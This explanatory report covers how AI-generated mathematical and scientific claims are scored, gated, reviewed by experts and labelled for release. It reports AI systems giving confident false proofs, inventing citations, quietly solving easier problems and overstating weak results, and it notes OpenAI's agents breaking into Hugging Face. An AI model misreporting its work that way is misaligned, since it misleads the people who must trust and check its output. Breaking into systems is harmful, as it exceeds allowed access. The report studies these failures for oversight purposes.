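| PubMedQA, Flan-T5-large | 44% | 45% | 46% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65% | 68% | 66% |

On SciFact, abstaining on the fifth of claims that models were least confident about cut the error rate by about ten percentage points, but on PubMedQA it slightly raised the error rate for all six models. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention greatly reduces error and matters more than the choice of model. They report that errors often halve when models abstain on enough claims, but their figures for abstaining on a tenth or a fifth only modestly support the first conclusion and contradict the second. When models abstained on a fifth of claims on PubMedQA, the best model was wrong 46% of the time and the worst 66%.

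The SciFact result is also more limited than it seems. When the researchers switched off the comparison with evidence, the system answered "not enough information" every time and scored 100%, so that must have been the correct answer for every claim in the test. The test therefore measured how often the system took a side when it shouldn't have, which was about 60% of the time, but it could not measure how many well-supported claims the system would have turned down.

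Splitting claims into conditions did not help accuracy either. Without that step, GPT-5.2's error rate on PubMedQA fell from 65% to 45%. The researchers defend the step because it lets readers see which part of a claim lacks support, which is useful even if the final answer is no better.

Both collections are very different from open research. The evidence is a few sentences of text, and somebody has already decided the right answer. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experimental design, numerical simulation or combining many documents. For an unsolved problem in mathematics, "not enough information" is the right answer at the start. The system then has to produce the missing evidence itself and recognise whether it has succeeded.

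### Why models guess

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy for its score. If developers train their models on such scores, or use them to choose which version to sell, they will end up with models that guess when they don't know the answer.

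Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The test should state a confidence target, t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels, and leaves

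p > t.

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. Each target equals the release threshold L/(L + W), with W set to 1 and L set to the penalty.

In the ten-question example, a model that answers everything scores 6 under ordinary marking, while one that answers only above 75% confidence scores 5. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model scores 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 and the second scores 5 − 3 = 2. This reverses the ranking, although neither model's answers have changed.

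Penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to answer only when it is confident, but does not make its confidence accurate. A model that is 95% sure of its wrong answers will keep giving them, and there are few graded answers to open problems that developers could use to correct its confidence.

Some newer models seem more likely to decline to answer when they can't solve a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing* reports that a Stanford mathematician sent OpenAI the same unsolved problem after each new release and received wrong solutions for about a year. In July 2025 an experimental model recognised that it couldn't solve the problem, and it also gave "no answer" to the hardest question at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This evidence is limited because it covers only two problems and comes from Noam Brown, who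 works for OpenAI.

A system can also decline most questions and still be wrong about most of those it answers. Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs, and gave an early version 700 unsolved Erdős problems. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the agent claimed to have solved 212, so its coverage was about 30%. Mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of these solutions and found 137 wrong. Only 13 of the 200 solved the problem as Erdős intended it, so by that standard the selective risk was 93.5%.

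### First Proof

The main field test of AI on research mathematics began in February 2026. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own work. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less but had never put the answers online, so a model could not look them up. They posted encrypted solutions, let anyone try the questions for about a week, and released the key on 13 February.

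Before that, they ran their own trials on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without follow-up questions or second chances. The prompt told the model an answer existed and asked for its best effort at a complete one, which did little to encourage it to abstain. The best answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially right. Tamara Kolda, who set question 10, thought the model's solution was better than hers, though it did not cite an earlier paper that contained the main idea.

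In most of the failures, the models gave no warning. On question 1, a model cited a short sketch on the author's website as if it were a detailed proof. On question 3, models often solved a related problem that already had a published solution. On question 5, a model in one run invented a paper and credited it with the result. In some attempts at question 2, models solved an easier version of the problem, and they disclosed this in only some of those cases.

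The clearest abstention was on question 6, which asks whether there is a constant that works for every network. ChatGPT replied that it could not answer, but proved that the constant, if it exists, is at most 1/2. Gemini claimed a full proof but was very vague about the final steps, and Daniel Spielman, who set the question, doubted that anyone could complete it. ChatGPT's reply is more useful to a mathematician because it contains a small true result and no false claim to refute.

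On 14 February, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems from an internal model that was still in training. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that at least five attempts were probably correct and that several others needed more review. OpenAI had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its staff had suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some steps after experts commented, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. Experts later accepted about five of the proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

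DeepMind entered two versions of a newer Aletheia, built on different models. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) confirms that neither version returned a solution to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. In some cases the agent output "No solution found", and in others it ran out of time. A separate checking prompt also rejected one attempt at problem 3 as wrong. The DeepMind team designed Aletheia to filter its own work in this way because they thought many mathematicians, with little time for checking, would accept fewer solutions in return for greater accuracy.

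| System | Problems answered | Judged correct | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | 10 | About 5 | 100% | About 50% |
| Aletheia, version A | 6 | 4 | 60% | 33% |
| Aletheia, version B | 6 | 5 | 60% | 17% |

DeepMind's headline result was six out of six, but the team used its own expertise to choose the better of the two solutions to each problem, so the figure partly reflects human judgement. The team also organised the evaluation, and some of the experts had ties to Google. The experts disagreed only about problem 8, where five of seven accepted version B's proof and the other two wanted more detail at a shaky step.

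OpenAI's staff filtered in a similar way by saying which proofs they believed. Of the six that they at some point thought likely to be correct, about five held up, which is roughly as good as version B. But OpenAI also published the rest, and other people had to work out which of those were worth reading.

Aletheia's caution had a drawback. It left four problems blank, and OpenAI's model probably solved two of them, problems 4 and 6. However, both versions of Aletheia solved problem 2, where OpenAI's attempt was wrong.

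### The second batch

Nobody had verified how much human help the February entries received, and most of the grading had consisted of informal discussion. For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the systems themselves. They took ten new problems from other mathematicians, after checking that several leading models could not solve them within 30 minutes. They then gave four systems 24 hours to work on the problems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that call commercial models many times and check the results.

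Thirty specialists refereed the answers in June 2026 without knowing which system had written each one. At least two specialists read each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning changes the referee trusted a competent mathematician to make without a second look. Poor writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer.

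| System | Answers | Passed | Failed | Failed answers that admitted to being incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The last column comes from the editors' summaries of the referees' reports. Only 5 of the 22 failed answers contained a clear statement that they were incomplete, and one of these, Momus's answer to problem 9, still continued as if the solution were complete. Momus's team also reported that timeouts had corrupted some of its runs and that the surrounding program had inserted disclaimers, so the model may not have written some of these statements in Momus's answers.

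No system solved Problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ProofCouncil made some progress and said clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT deduced the result in a few lines from an almost identical theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. Both answers received the verdict "reject".

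The test called for ten solutions from each system, and the grades did not distinguish an honest partial answer from a confident false one, so it rewarded guessing, as ordinary marking does. OpenAI also prompted ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof. This may be why ChatGPT never admitted failure, but the other systems differed from it in too many ways for anyone to be sure.

Suppose the organisers had used a confidence target of 50%, with one point for a pass, nothing for an admitted partial answer and minus one for any other failure. ProofCouncil would have scored 6 − 2 = 4, UCLA's system 5 − 4 = 1, ChatGPT 5 − 5 = 0 and Momus 1 − 6 = −5. UCLA's system and ChatGPT each had five proofs pass, but UCLA's would have scored higher because it admitted one more partial answer.

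False confidence makes more work for whoever has to check the proof. The referees repeatedly found that the systems explained routine steps in detail but covered the hardest one too briefly, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. ChatGPT presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete proof, but the answer misquoted a theorem at the crucial point. The theorem holds for almost every starting condition, but the proof needed it to hold for all of them. The editors thought a non-specialist would have struggled to find the error.

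### Gates outside the model

Models do not reliably stop themselves from making unsupported claims, so some developers leave the decision to a separate program that blocks a claim unless the system can produce a record to support it.

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built two such gates for an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. Before an experiment, the first gate checks that the agent's plan names the files and measurements that would prove success, and rejects the plan if it contains placeholders such as "to be generated". After the experiment, the second gate checks the log to confirm that the run exists, finished and produced the files. If the plan sets a range for a measurement, the second gate also checks that the measurement falls within it.

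Chen ran three versions of the agent once on each of eight small tasks, all with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no gates, only prompts that asked the model to criticise its own work, the agent reported success on all eight tasks but had a valid record for none. With only the gate after the run, Chen counted two false claims. With both gates, there were no false claims; seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth.

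These results are weaker than they look. The version without gates did not have to keep a log, so its lack of records is not very surprising. In Chen's case studies, the version with one gate correctly rejected both false claims. Adding an earlier gate avoided running badly planned experiments, but it was not needed to stop the false reports. Chen's tables are also inconsistent about whether the one-gate version completed five tasks or six. Chen argues that one run per task is enough because a record either exists or does not, but an agent might keep a record on one run and not on the next.

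*AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a gate that checks whether evidence exists and how good it is. A second AI agent reviews each result. This reviewer receives the hypothesis, plan, files and success criteria, but not the first agent's reasoning, so that it is less likely to repeat the same assumptions. If the reviewer does not pass the result, the system must diagnose the problem, revise the experiment or run it again.

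In one test, the system had to multiply two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds, with accurate results and timings that varied by less than 20%. Its first attempt was fast and accurate, but the timings varied too much, so the gate rejected it. The system then found that it had confused the total time used by all the processor's cores with elapsed time. After correcting this, it measured 3.4 milliseconds. In another test, on classifying tweets about disasters, the system stopped when its score levelled off at 0.805, short of the 0.835 target, and recorded a negative result.

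EvoMap also counted the confirmed errors in work by its own system, AutoResearch, and four rivals. In a task on matching images with text, AutoResearch made 5 errors and the others made 11 to 27. In the matrix task, it made 4 and the others made 5 to 8. EvoMap chose and audited both tasks itself, and a difference between 4 errors and 5 could easily be chance.

A gate that checks records can show that an experiment took place and produced a certain number, but not that the number is right. If a programming error made the drug analysis count some patients twice, the log would still show a finished run and the file would still contain a doubled risk, so all of Chen's checks would pass. In the matrix test, the gate caught the timing mistake only because it made the measurements erratic. If the mistake had made every measurement wrong by the same amount, the result could have met all three criteria.

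So a gate needs at least one check that would probably fail if the claim were false. For a written proof, this means examining the reasoning. On problem 7, version A of Aletheia passed its own checks with a proof that used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, even though the rule can fail for infinite shapes and holds only for finite ones. The First Proof organisers had seen the same mistake in their own trials, so models seem prone to it.

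*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that has to justify each step of a proof separately. The researchers cut Aletheia's answer down to the faulty argument and ran the checker on it ten times. The checker did not accept the argument in nine runs. In the other, it marked the bad step as valid without examining it carefully. It also accepted version B's correct proof of the same problem, after flagging two possible errors that turned out to be harmless. Passing a check like this is a better reason to trust a proof than a log entry, but one faulty proof is too few to show how often the checker would miss a mistake.

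## Passing a claim to domain experts

Automatic checks can block a claim that has no record behind it, but someone who knows the subject still has to judge the reasoning. Escalation means passing a claim to such people before deciding whether to release it. A laboratory that wants to do this has five choices to make:

- What triggers a referral? The laboratory could refer every claim, only those whose probability of being true falls between its two thresholds, or only those its own system flags.
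- Who are the experts, and who picks them?
- What may they see, and what may they say in public?
- Can they stop a release, or only advise?
- How long do they have, and what happens if they haven't finished by then?

People tend to neglect the last question. For an urgent claim such as the hypothetical kidney warning, the laboratory might give a kidney specialist and a statistician ten days to review it, then publish it with a note that their review is unfinished.

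### Systems that pause for a person

Some research systems stop on their own to ask for help. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Research, a group of AI agents that search the literature, analyse data and revise a hypothesis in repeated cycles. In its semi-autonomous mode, one agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or wait for the user.

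The agent should wait if findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis, or if the same evidence supports several conclusions and an expert has to choose. It should also wait if the user's question is ambiguous, the possible next steps are incompatible, or the next analysis would be a large one that the user never requested. Finally, it should wait if the work appears finished, either because it has answered the question well enough or because the hypothesis is well supported and more research would add little.

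The last two triggers are probably the most useful for release decisions, because they apply to claims that look finished, which a laboratory is about to announce. The others depend on the system detecting a problem, which it will not do if the same programming error affects every analysis. The list also doesn't account for the stakes. A laboratory could add a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as referring every claim about a drug that patients already take.

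It is unclear whether the pauses come at the right moments. Weidener and colleagues tested only the agent that analyses data, which answered 48.8% of the open-ended questions in a biology benchmark correctly. The system also has a fully autonomous mode, which by default can run for up to 20 cycles without consulting anyone.

### The unit-distance proof

The best example of escalation so far concerns the problem of how many pairs of dots can be exactly 1 unit apart when n dots are placed on a plane. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled square grid has slightly more than n such pairs, about n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements, for ever larger n, with at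 least n to the power 1 + ε such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Two dots are 1 unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1, so it helps to have a number system with many numbers of absolute value 1. Erdős took more and more dots from one number system, while the model kept the size of its numbers within a fixed limit and moved to increasingly complicated number systems.

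OpenAI announced the result on 20 May (*Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, 2026). Before that, it had privately sent the proof to outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a human version of the proof, followed by nine personal comments. It cites a web page that the mathematicians consulted on 9 May, which suggests that they had the proof at least eleven days before the announcement.

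Daniel Litt recalls that two people at OpenAI asked him to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and that he soon became convinced it was correct. Melanie Matchett Wood had never heard of the problem. OpenAI seems to have chosen several of the nine experts for their knowledge of the methods used in the proof, while Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom knew the problem itself. Including both kinds of expert is sensible. A kidney specialist, for example, may know whether a drug warning is plausible but miss a statistical mistake that invalidates it.

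Even an expert can misunderstand a claim if he hears it before he has the exact statement. Timothy Gowers first heard the news from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck on a video call and spent an evening wrongly believing that the model had proved the conjecture. He learned of his mistake from an email the next morning.

The group did much more than confirm the proof:

- They shortened it. The model's argument had to control many prime numbers at once. Will Sawin saw that one was enough, and the whole proof now takes a few pages.
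- They worked out a value for ε, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin published a separate paper on an explicit bound, and by early June other people had posted computer files that tried to improve it.
- They traced its ideas to earlier papers. Wood complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite this work.
- They explained why people had missed it. According to Sawin, if one replaces Erdős's number system with another and otherwise follows his method, the bound comes out the same, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.
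- They looked for its limits. Sawin described serious obstacles to using the method for two related problems, one of them the same question in three dimensions.

They also disagreed mildly about its importance. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Bloom thought it had taught mathematicians something about geometry, but probably less than a proof of the conjecture would have. Companies seldom include such qualifications in their own announcements.

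This success may be hard to repeat. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking went smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. OpenAI also chose the reviewers, and the proof it sent them turned out to be correct. Wood pointed out that readers learn nothing from the result about the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expected that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thought mathematicians were not ready for this.

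### The advisory group

By September OpenAI had far more results to release. It said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI had asked several mathematicians to form an external board. According to the advisory group (AGMAI), they and OpenAI agreed to create an independent group instead, and the mathematicians invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, whose nine members include Gowers and Wood.

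The members are unpaid and cannot overrule OpenAI, but they may publish their advice, criticise the company in public and offer unrequested advice. According to *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026), the group will not advise OpenAI on how fast to advance its mathematical research. This is a serious limitation, because the speed of research determines how many claims people must check. The group still came close to this subject when it asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

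Rai also reports that OpenAI said the group would review results and help assess their significance. The group describes its immediate task as advising on how to release the results, which is more realistic because nine people could hardly referee a hundred proofs spanning most areas of mathematics. They could consult other mathematicians, though, and AGMAI received over 600 replies to a survey about responsible release before it published its recommendations on 29 September.

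The day after OpenAI announced the group, one of its members, Hairer (2026), described its weaknesses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. Hairer wrote that nine people could not represent the range of opinion in mathematics, that companies could ignore them, and that it would be naive to think companies would not use their statements for publicity. El Comercio, a Peruvian newspaper, quoted the last warning when it raised the possibility that the group would serve as a public-relations shield.

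Hairer joined anyway, because he had signed the Fields medallists' letter demanding urgent action and felt it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to the companies. He argued that mathematicians could hardly complain about companies releasing results badly if they would not say how to do it properly. In a reply below the post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards.

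The first test came on 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had consulted the group about the release. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a campaigning organisation, accused the company of ignoring the group's central request, which was to stop testing such problems on internal models. It also called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could have taken advice on how to publish its results while rejecting the advice not to produce them in this way.

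A group with no power over a company's decisions would be of little use without the right to publish its advice. Publication at least lets outsiders see which parts the company ignored. The five physicists who hold OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof do have power, since Hindustan Times reports that they will decide what to do with it. But *Getting Access*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, complains that they are keeping the proof secret for their own use.

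### What experts are allowed to see

How well reviewers can judge a claim depends on the material they are given. The unit-distance group saw both the proof and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote on the way to the proof. The chain of thought gave them information they could not have got from the proof alone. Arul Shankar noticed that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and Wang found signs that it had drawn on particular earlier papers.

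Outside safety investigators have had a harder time at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigators were two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually six. In November OpenAI announced four outside assessments of its internal models. In many cases, according to Mother Jones, OpenAI can approve the researchers and choose which staff they talk to. It can also withhold information from Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, for reasons that include protecting OpenAI's intellectual property. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but these restrictions would weaken any review.

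| | Unit-distance proof | AGMAI | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A claim to have disproved a famous conjecture | Protests over earlier releases, and over 100 unpublished results | A break-in by OpenAI's agents |
| Experts | Nine mathematicians whom OpenAI approached | Nine mathematicians, some approached by OpenAI and the others invited by them | Three safety researchers |
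| What they could see and say | The proof and the model's reasoning; they published criticisms with their own version | Confidential material stays private; otherwise they may say what they like | More material than they could read; they published a report |
| Power | Judged the proof; OpenAI made the announcement | Advice only | Reported findings |
| Time | Probably at least 11 days before the announcement | 8 days from OpenAI's announcement to the first general advice | 6 days on site |

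### The workload

The second round of First Proof needed 30 specialists to referee 39 answers. At that rate, refereeing OpenAI's October manuscripts would have required about 555 specialists, from fields where only a few people may be able to follow a given proof.

Much of this work goes into claims that fail. Google DeepMind's early-2026 study of its agent Aletheia's attempts at Erdős problems shows how many solutions passed each stage of checking. The last of these counts comes from *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which describes how human experts evaluated the claims after an AI system had screened them.

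| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked "open" in Bloom's database | 700 |
| Problems the agent claimed to have solved | 212 |
| Solutions on which experts reached a verdict | 200 |
| Solutions that were not wrong | 63 |
| Solutions to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Solutions that seemed to be new | 5 |

The experts judged 40 solutions for every one that seemed new. Of the 63 solutions that were not wrong, 50 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. A computer can't catch this kind of mistake without an agreed version of the right question, and someone who knows the problem has to write it. The experts also found that eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

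The figure of 13 out of 700 gives a fair idea of how little usable mathematics came out of a large number of claims. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading it as a success rate, because it mixes new proofs with old ones and because "open" was only the database's label.

Money may relieve some of the pressure by giving specialists time away from teaching, although it cannot quickly increase their number. On 15 October OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds science, committed $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians examine and understand AI results. The foundation will distribute the funding, so the companies will not choose their own examiners. Split equally among the 722 manuscripts, $15 million would be about $21,000 each, but it must also pay for other things, such as workshops on using AI tools.

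### How much a reviewer's approval is worth

The earlier formulas assumed that experts always reach the right answer. Suppose instead that a reviewer passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that a claim has a 60% chance of being true before the review. Out of 1,000 such claims, 600 are true and the reviewer passes 570 of them. The other 400 are false and the reviewer passes 80. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability

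570/(570 + 80) = 0.88.

A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first's would pass 95% of those 570 true claims, about 542, and 20% of the 80 false ones, or 16. The probability that a claim is true rises to 542/(542 + 16), or 0.97, if both reviewers approve it. If the release threshold is 0.90, a claim needs both approvals.

The second figure depends heavily on the two reviews being independent. Suppose the 80 false claims passed the first review because they all contain an error that nobody in the field knows to look for. The second reviewer then passes all 80 as well, and the probability that a claim passing both reviews is true is 542/(542 + 80), or 0.87. That is slightly lower than after one review, because the second reviewer wrongly rejects some true claims and catches no false ones.

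Reality is probably somewhere in between. If half of the 80 false claims contain an error that every reviewer misses and the rest were approved by chance, a claim with two approvals has about a 0.92 probability of being true. A third approval from a reviewer with the same training would raise that by less than one percentage point.

Specialists share blind spots. Nearly everyone who worked on the unit-distance problem believed Erdős's conjecture, so most tried to prove it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and says it never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. People who share an assumption when searching for a proof may well share it when checking one. Two reviewers are also not independent if the second knows that the first approved, or if both rely on a summary written by the company.

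A laboratory therefore gains more from reviewers who use different methods than from extra reviewers who use the same one. One reviewer could check the written proof line by line while another tries to build a counterexample to its main lemma. For the kidney finding, one could check the analysis while another looks for the effect in a different hospital's records.

### Experts who have already answered the question

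A researcher who has spent months on a question is well placed to judge someone else's answer to it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in a test they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

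The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

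A review that only checked records might well have passed this work, because it took knowledge of the subject to see that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the method's drawbacks. The authors who reviewed the papers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Each review took days, so the study covered only two papers. The person who knows a question best is often a competitor. Tristan Buckmaster would have been an obvious choice to check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but he was trying to solve the problem first.

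Ordinary peer review avoids some of these problems but depends a good deal on luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The committees also judged interest and originality, so those papers were not necessarily wrong. But NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to check every line, so acceptance is limited evidence that a result is correct.

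Acceptance of a paper is even weaker evidence when papers cost almost nothing to produce, because a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each reviewer passes 20% of false claims, a false claim sent to ten independent reviewers has an 89% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that cites an acceptance should also disclose the rejections.

### Whether AI reviewers can relieve the experts

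The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, no AI review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. This is encouraging, but the drafts were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The agents mostly added caveats to their findings, when they needed to redesign the research.

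The Erdős study gives a rough idea of how often AI checking lets mistakes through. Aletheia checked its own work before claiming a solution, yet experts found 137 of 200 claims wrong. It claimed nothing on the other 488 problems. If the checks stopped one wrong attempt on each of those, then 137 of 625 wrong attempts, or 22%, got through. The rate would be higher if some of the 488 attempts were correct or were never real attempts, and lower if Aletheia had discarded several wrong proofs for each problem.

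An AI reviewer that passes many false claims can still save experts a lot of time. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and the reviewer passes 95% of the true ones and 22% of the false ones, experts have 293 claims to read (95 true and 198 false), about 70% fewer. Only about a third of those 293 are true, so the reviewer's approval justifies showing a claim to an expert but not releasing it.

The AI reviewer has also rejected five true claims. To catch such mistakes, the laboratory should have experts read a random sample of the rejected claims, as well as any that would matter a great deal if true.

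Relying on AI reviewers is riskiest when experts are too busy to check the reviewers' output. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details. The researchers had six days on site, which left little time to find these problems.

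## Releasing unsettled results with labels and corrections

There are too few experts to review every AI-generated finding before release. A laboratory can instead publish a finding, label it with the checks it has passed, and correct mistakes in public. Outsiders can then look for errors the laboratory missed, and people working on the same question can adjust their plans. But this only works if readers notice the label and somebody makes the corrections.

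The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. The audit found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers, and the rate rose more than twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, although many may not have known of the problem. A laboratory that intends to correct its mistakes later should therefore say who will make the corrections and how readers will find out about them.

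### What a useful label contains

In spring 2026 several mathematicians began posting papers they described as "AI generated, human verified". A reader cannot tell from this description whether the human followed every step or only skimmed the argument, or whether anyone looked for earlier work.

A verification status is more useful if it answers the four questions about evidence separately. For each question it should give the check, who made it and when, and it should mention the checks that nobody has made. For the kidney finding, it might look like this:

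| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Is the analysis correct? | A second team in our laboratory reran it from the raw records on 3 March and got the same figures. No outside statistician has seen it. |
| Does the checked statement match the announced one? | Yes. Both teams counted diagnoses of kidney failure. |
| Is it new, and have we credited earlier work? | An AI system searched the literature up to January. No person has repeated the search. |
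| Does it mean what readers will think? | The risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. All the patients came from one group of hospitals. |

The status should also identify the version of the paper and list any unpublished results the paper relies on, so that readers can tell what is affected if one of those results fails. For a proof with Lean code, the status should specify whether the code covers the lemmas or only the main theorem. In the Navier–Stokes case, readers could not tell this from the words "formally verified". Because a laboratory usually writes its own label, it should publish enough evidence for others to check the label.

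In the earlier formula, a label reduces L, the loss from releasing a false claim, because readers rely on the claim less. If a label halved L for the kidney finding, from 10 to 5, while W stayed at 5, the release threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. This assumes that patients see the label, since L hardly changes if they see only a headline.

### AGMAI's recommendations

The most detailed advice on releasing unsettled results comes from AGMAI, the nine-member advisory group, which published its recommendations on 29 September 2026. Over 600 people had replied to its survey about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but given no details. AGMAI writes that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey like this, so the replies are a rough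 guide to what mathematicians in general think.

In its document, AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. The Indian Express summarises the group's worry as a two-tier system, in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians lose touch with their own subject. According to Capucci's (2026) short summary of the document, the group also says companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to the best models.

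If a company does produce significant results, AGMAI calls on it to release them as soon as possible. A company that releases results nobody understands must also make sure that people come to understand them, partly by funding the work this takes. But mathematicians, not the company, should direct that work.

When a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper, AGMAI sees no need for new rules. That person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. For papers that nobody yet understands, it makes five recommendations:

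1. **Sources and writing.** The company should search the literature for ideas related to those in the proof, and cite the papers that introduced them even if the model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a normal mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. If the models can't do this well, the company must still do the best it can.
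2. **Repository.** The company should deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent identifier and a record of later changes, and preferably a place for comments. The company should not use the release to market its models.
3. **Method.** For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. AGMAI also encourages companies to publish the model's first output, before anyone tidied it up.
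4. **Formalisation.** The company should formalise proofs as far as possible. If this would cause an unacceptable delay, it should state clearly how far the formalisation has got. For example, it might cover everything except some standard results that mathematicians already accept.
5. **Selection and failures.** The company should explain how it came to use AI on each problem. When it releases many results at once, it should add a document that lists them all, explains how it chose the problems, and says how many problems of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.

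AGMAI treats financial support for human understanding as a second step. The amount should depend on how important and complex the results are, and existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money.

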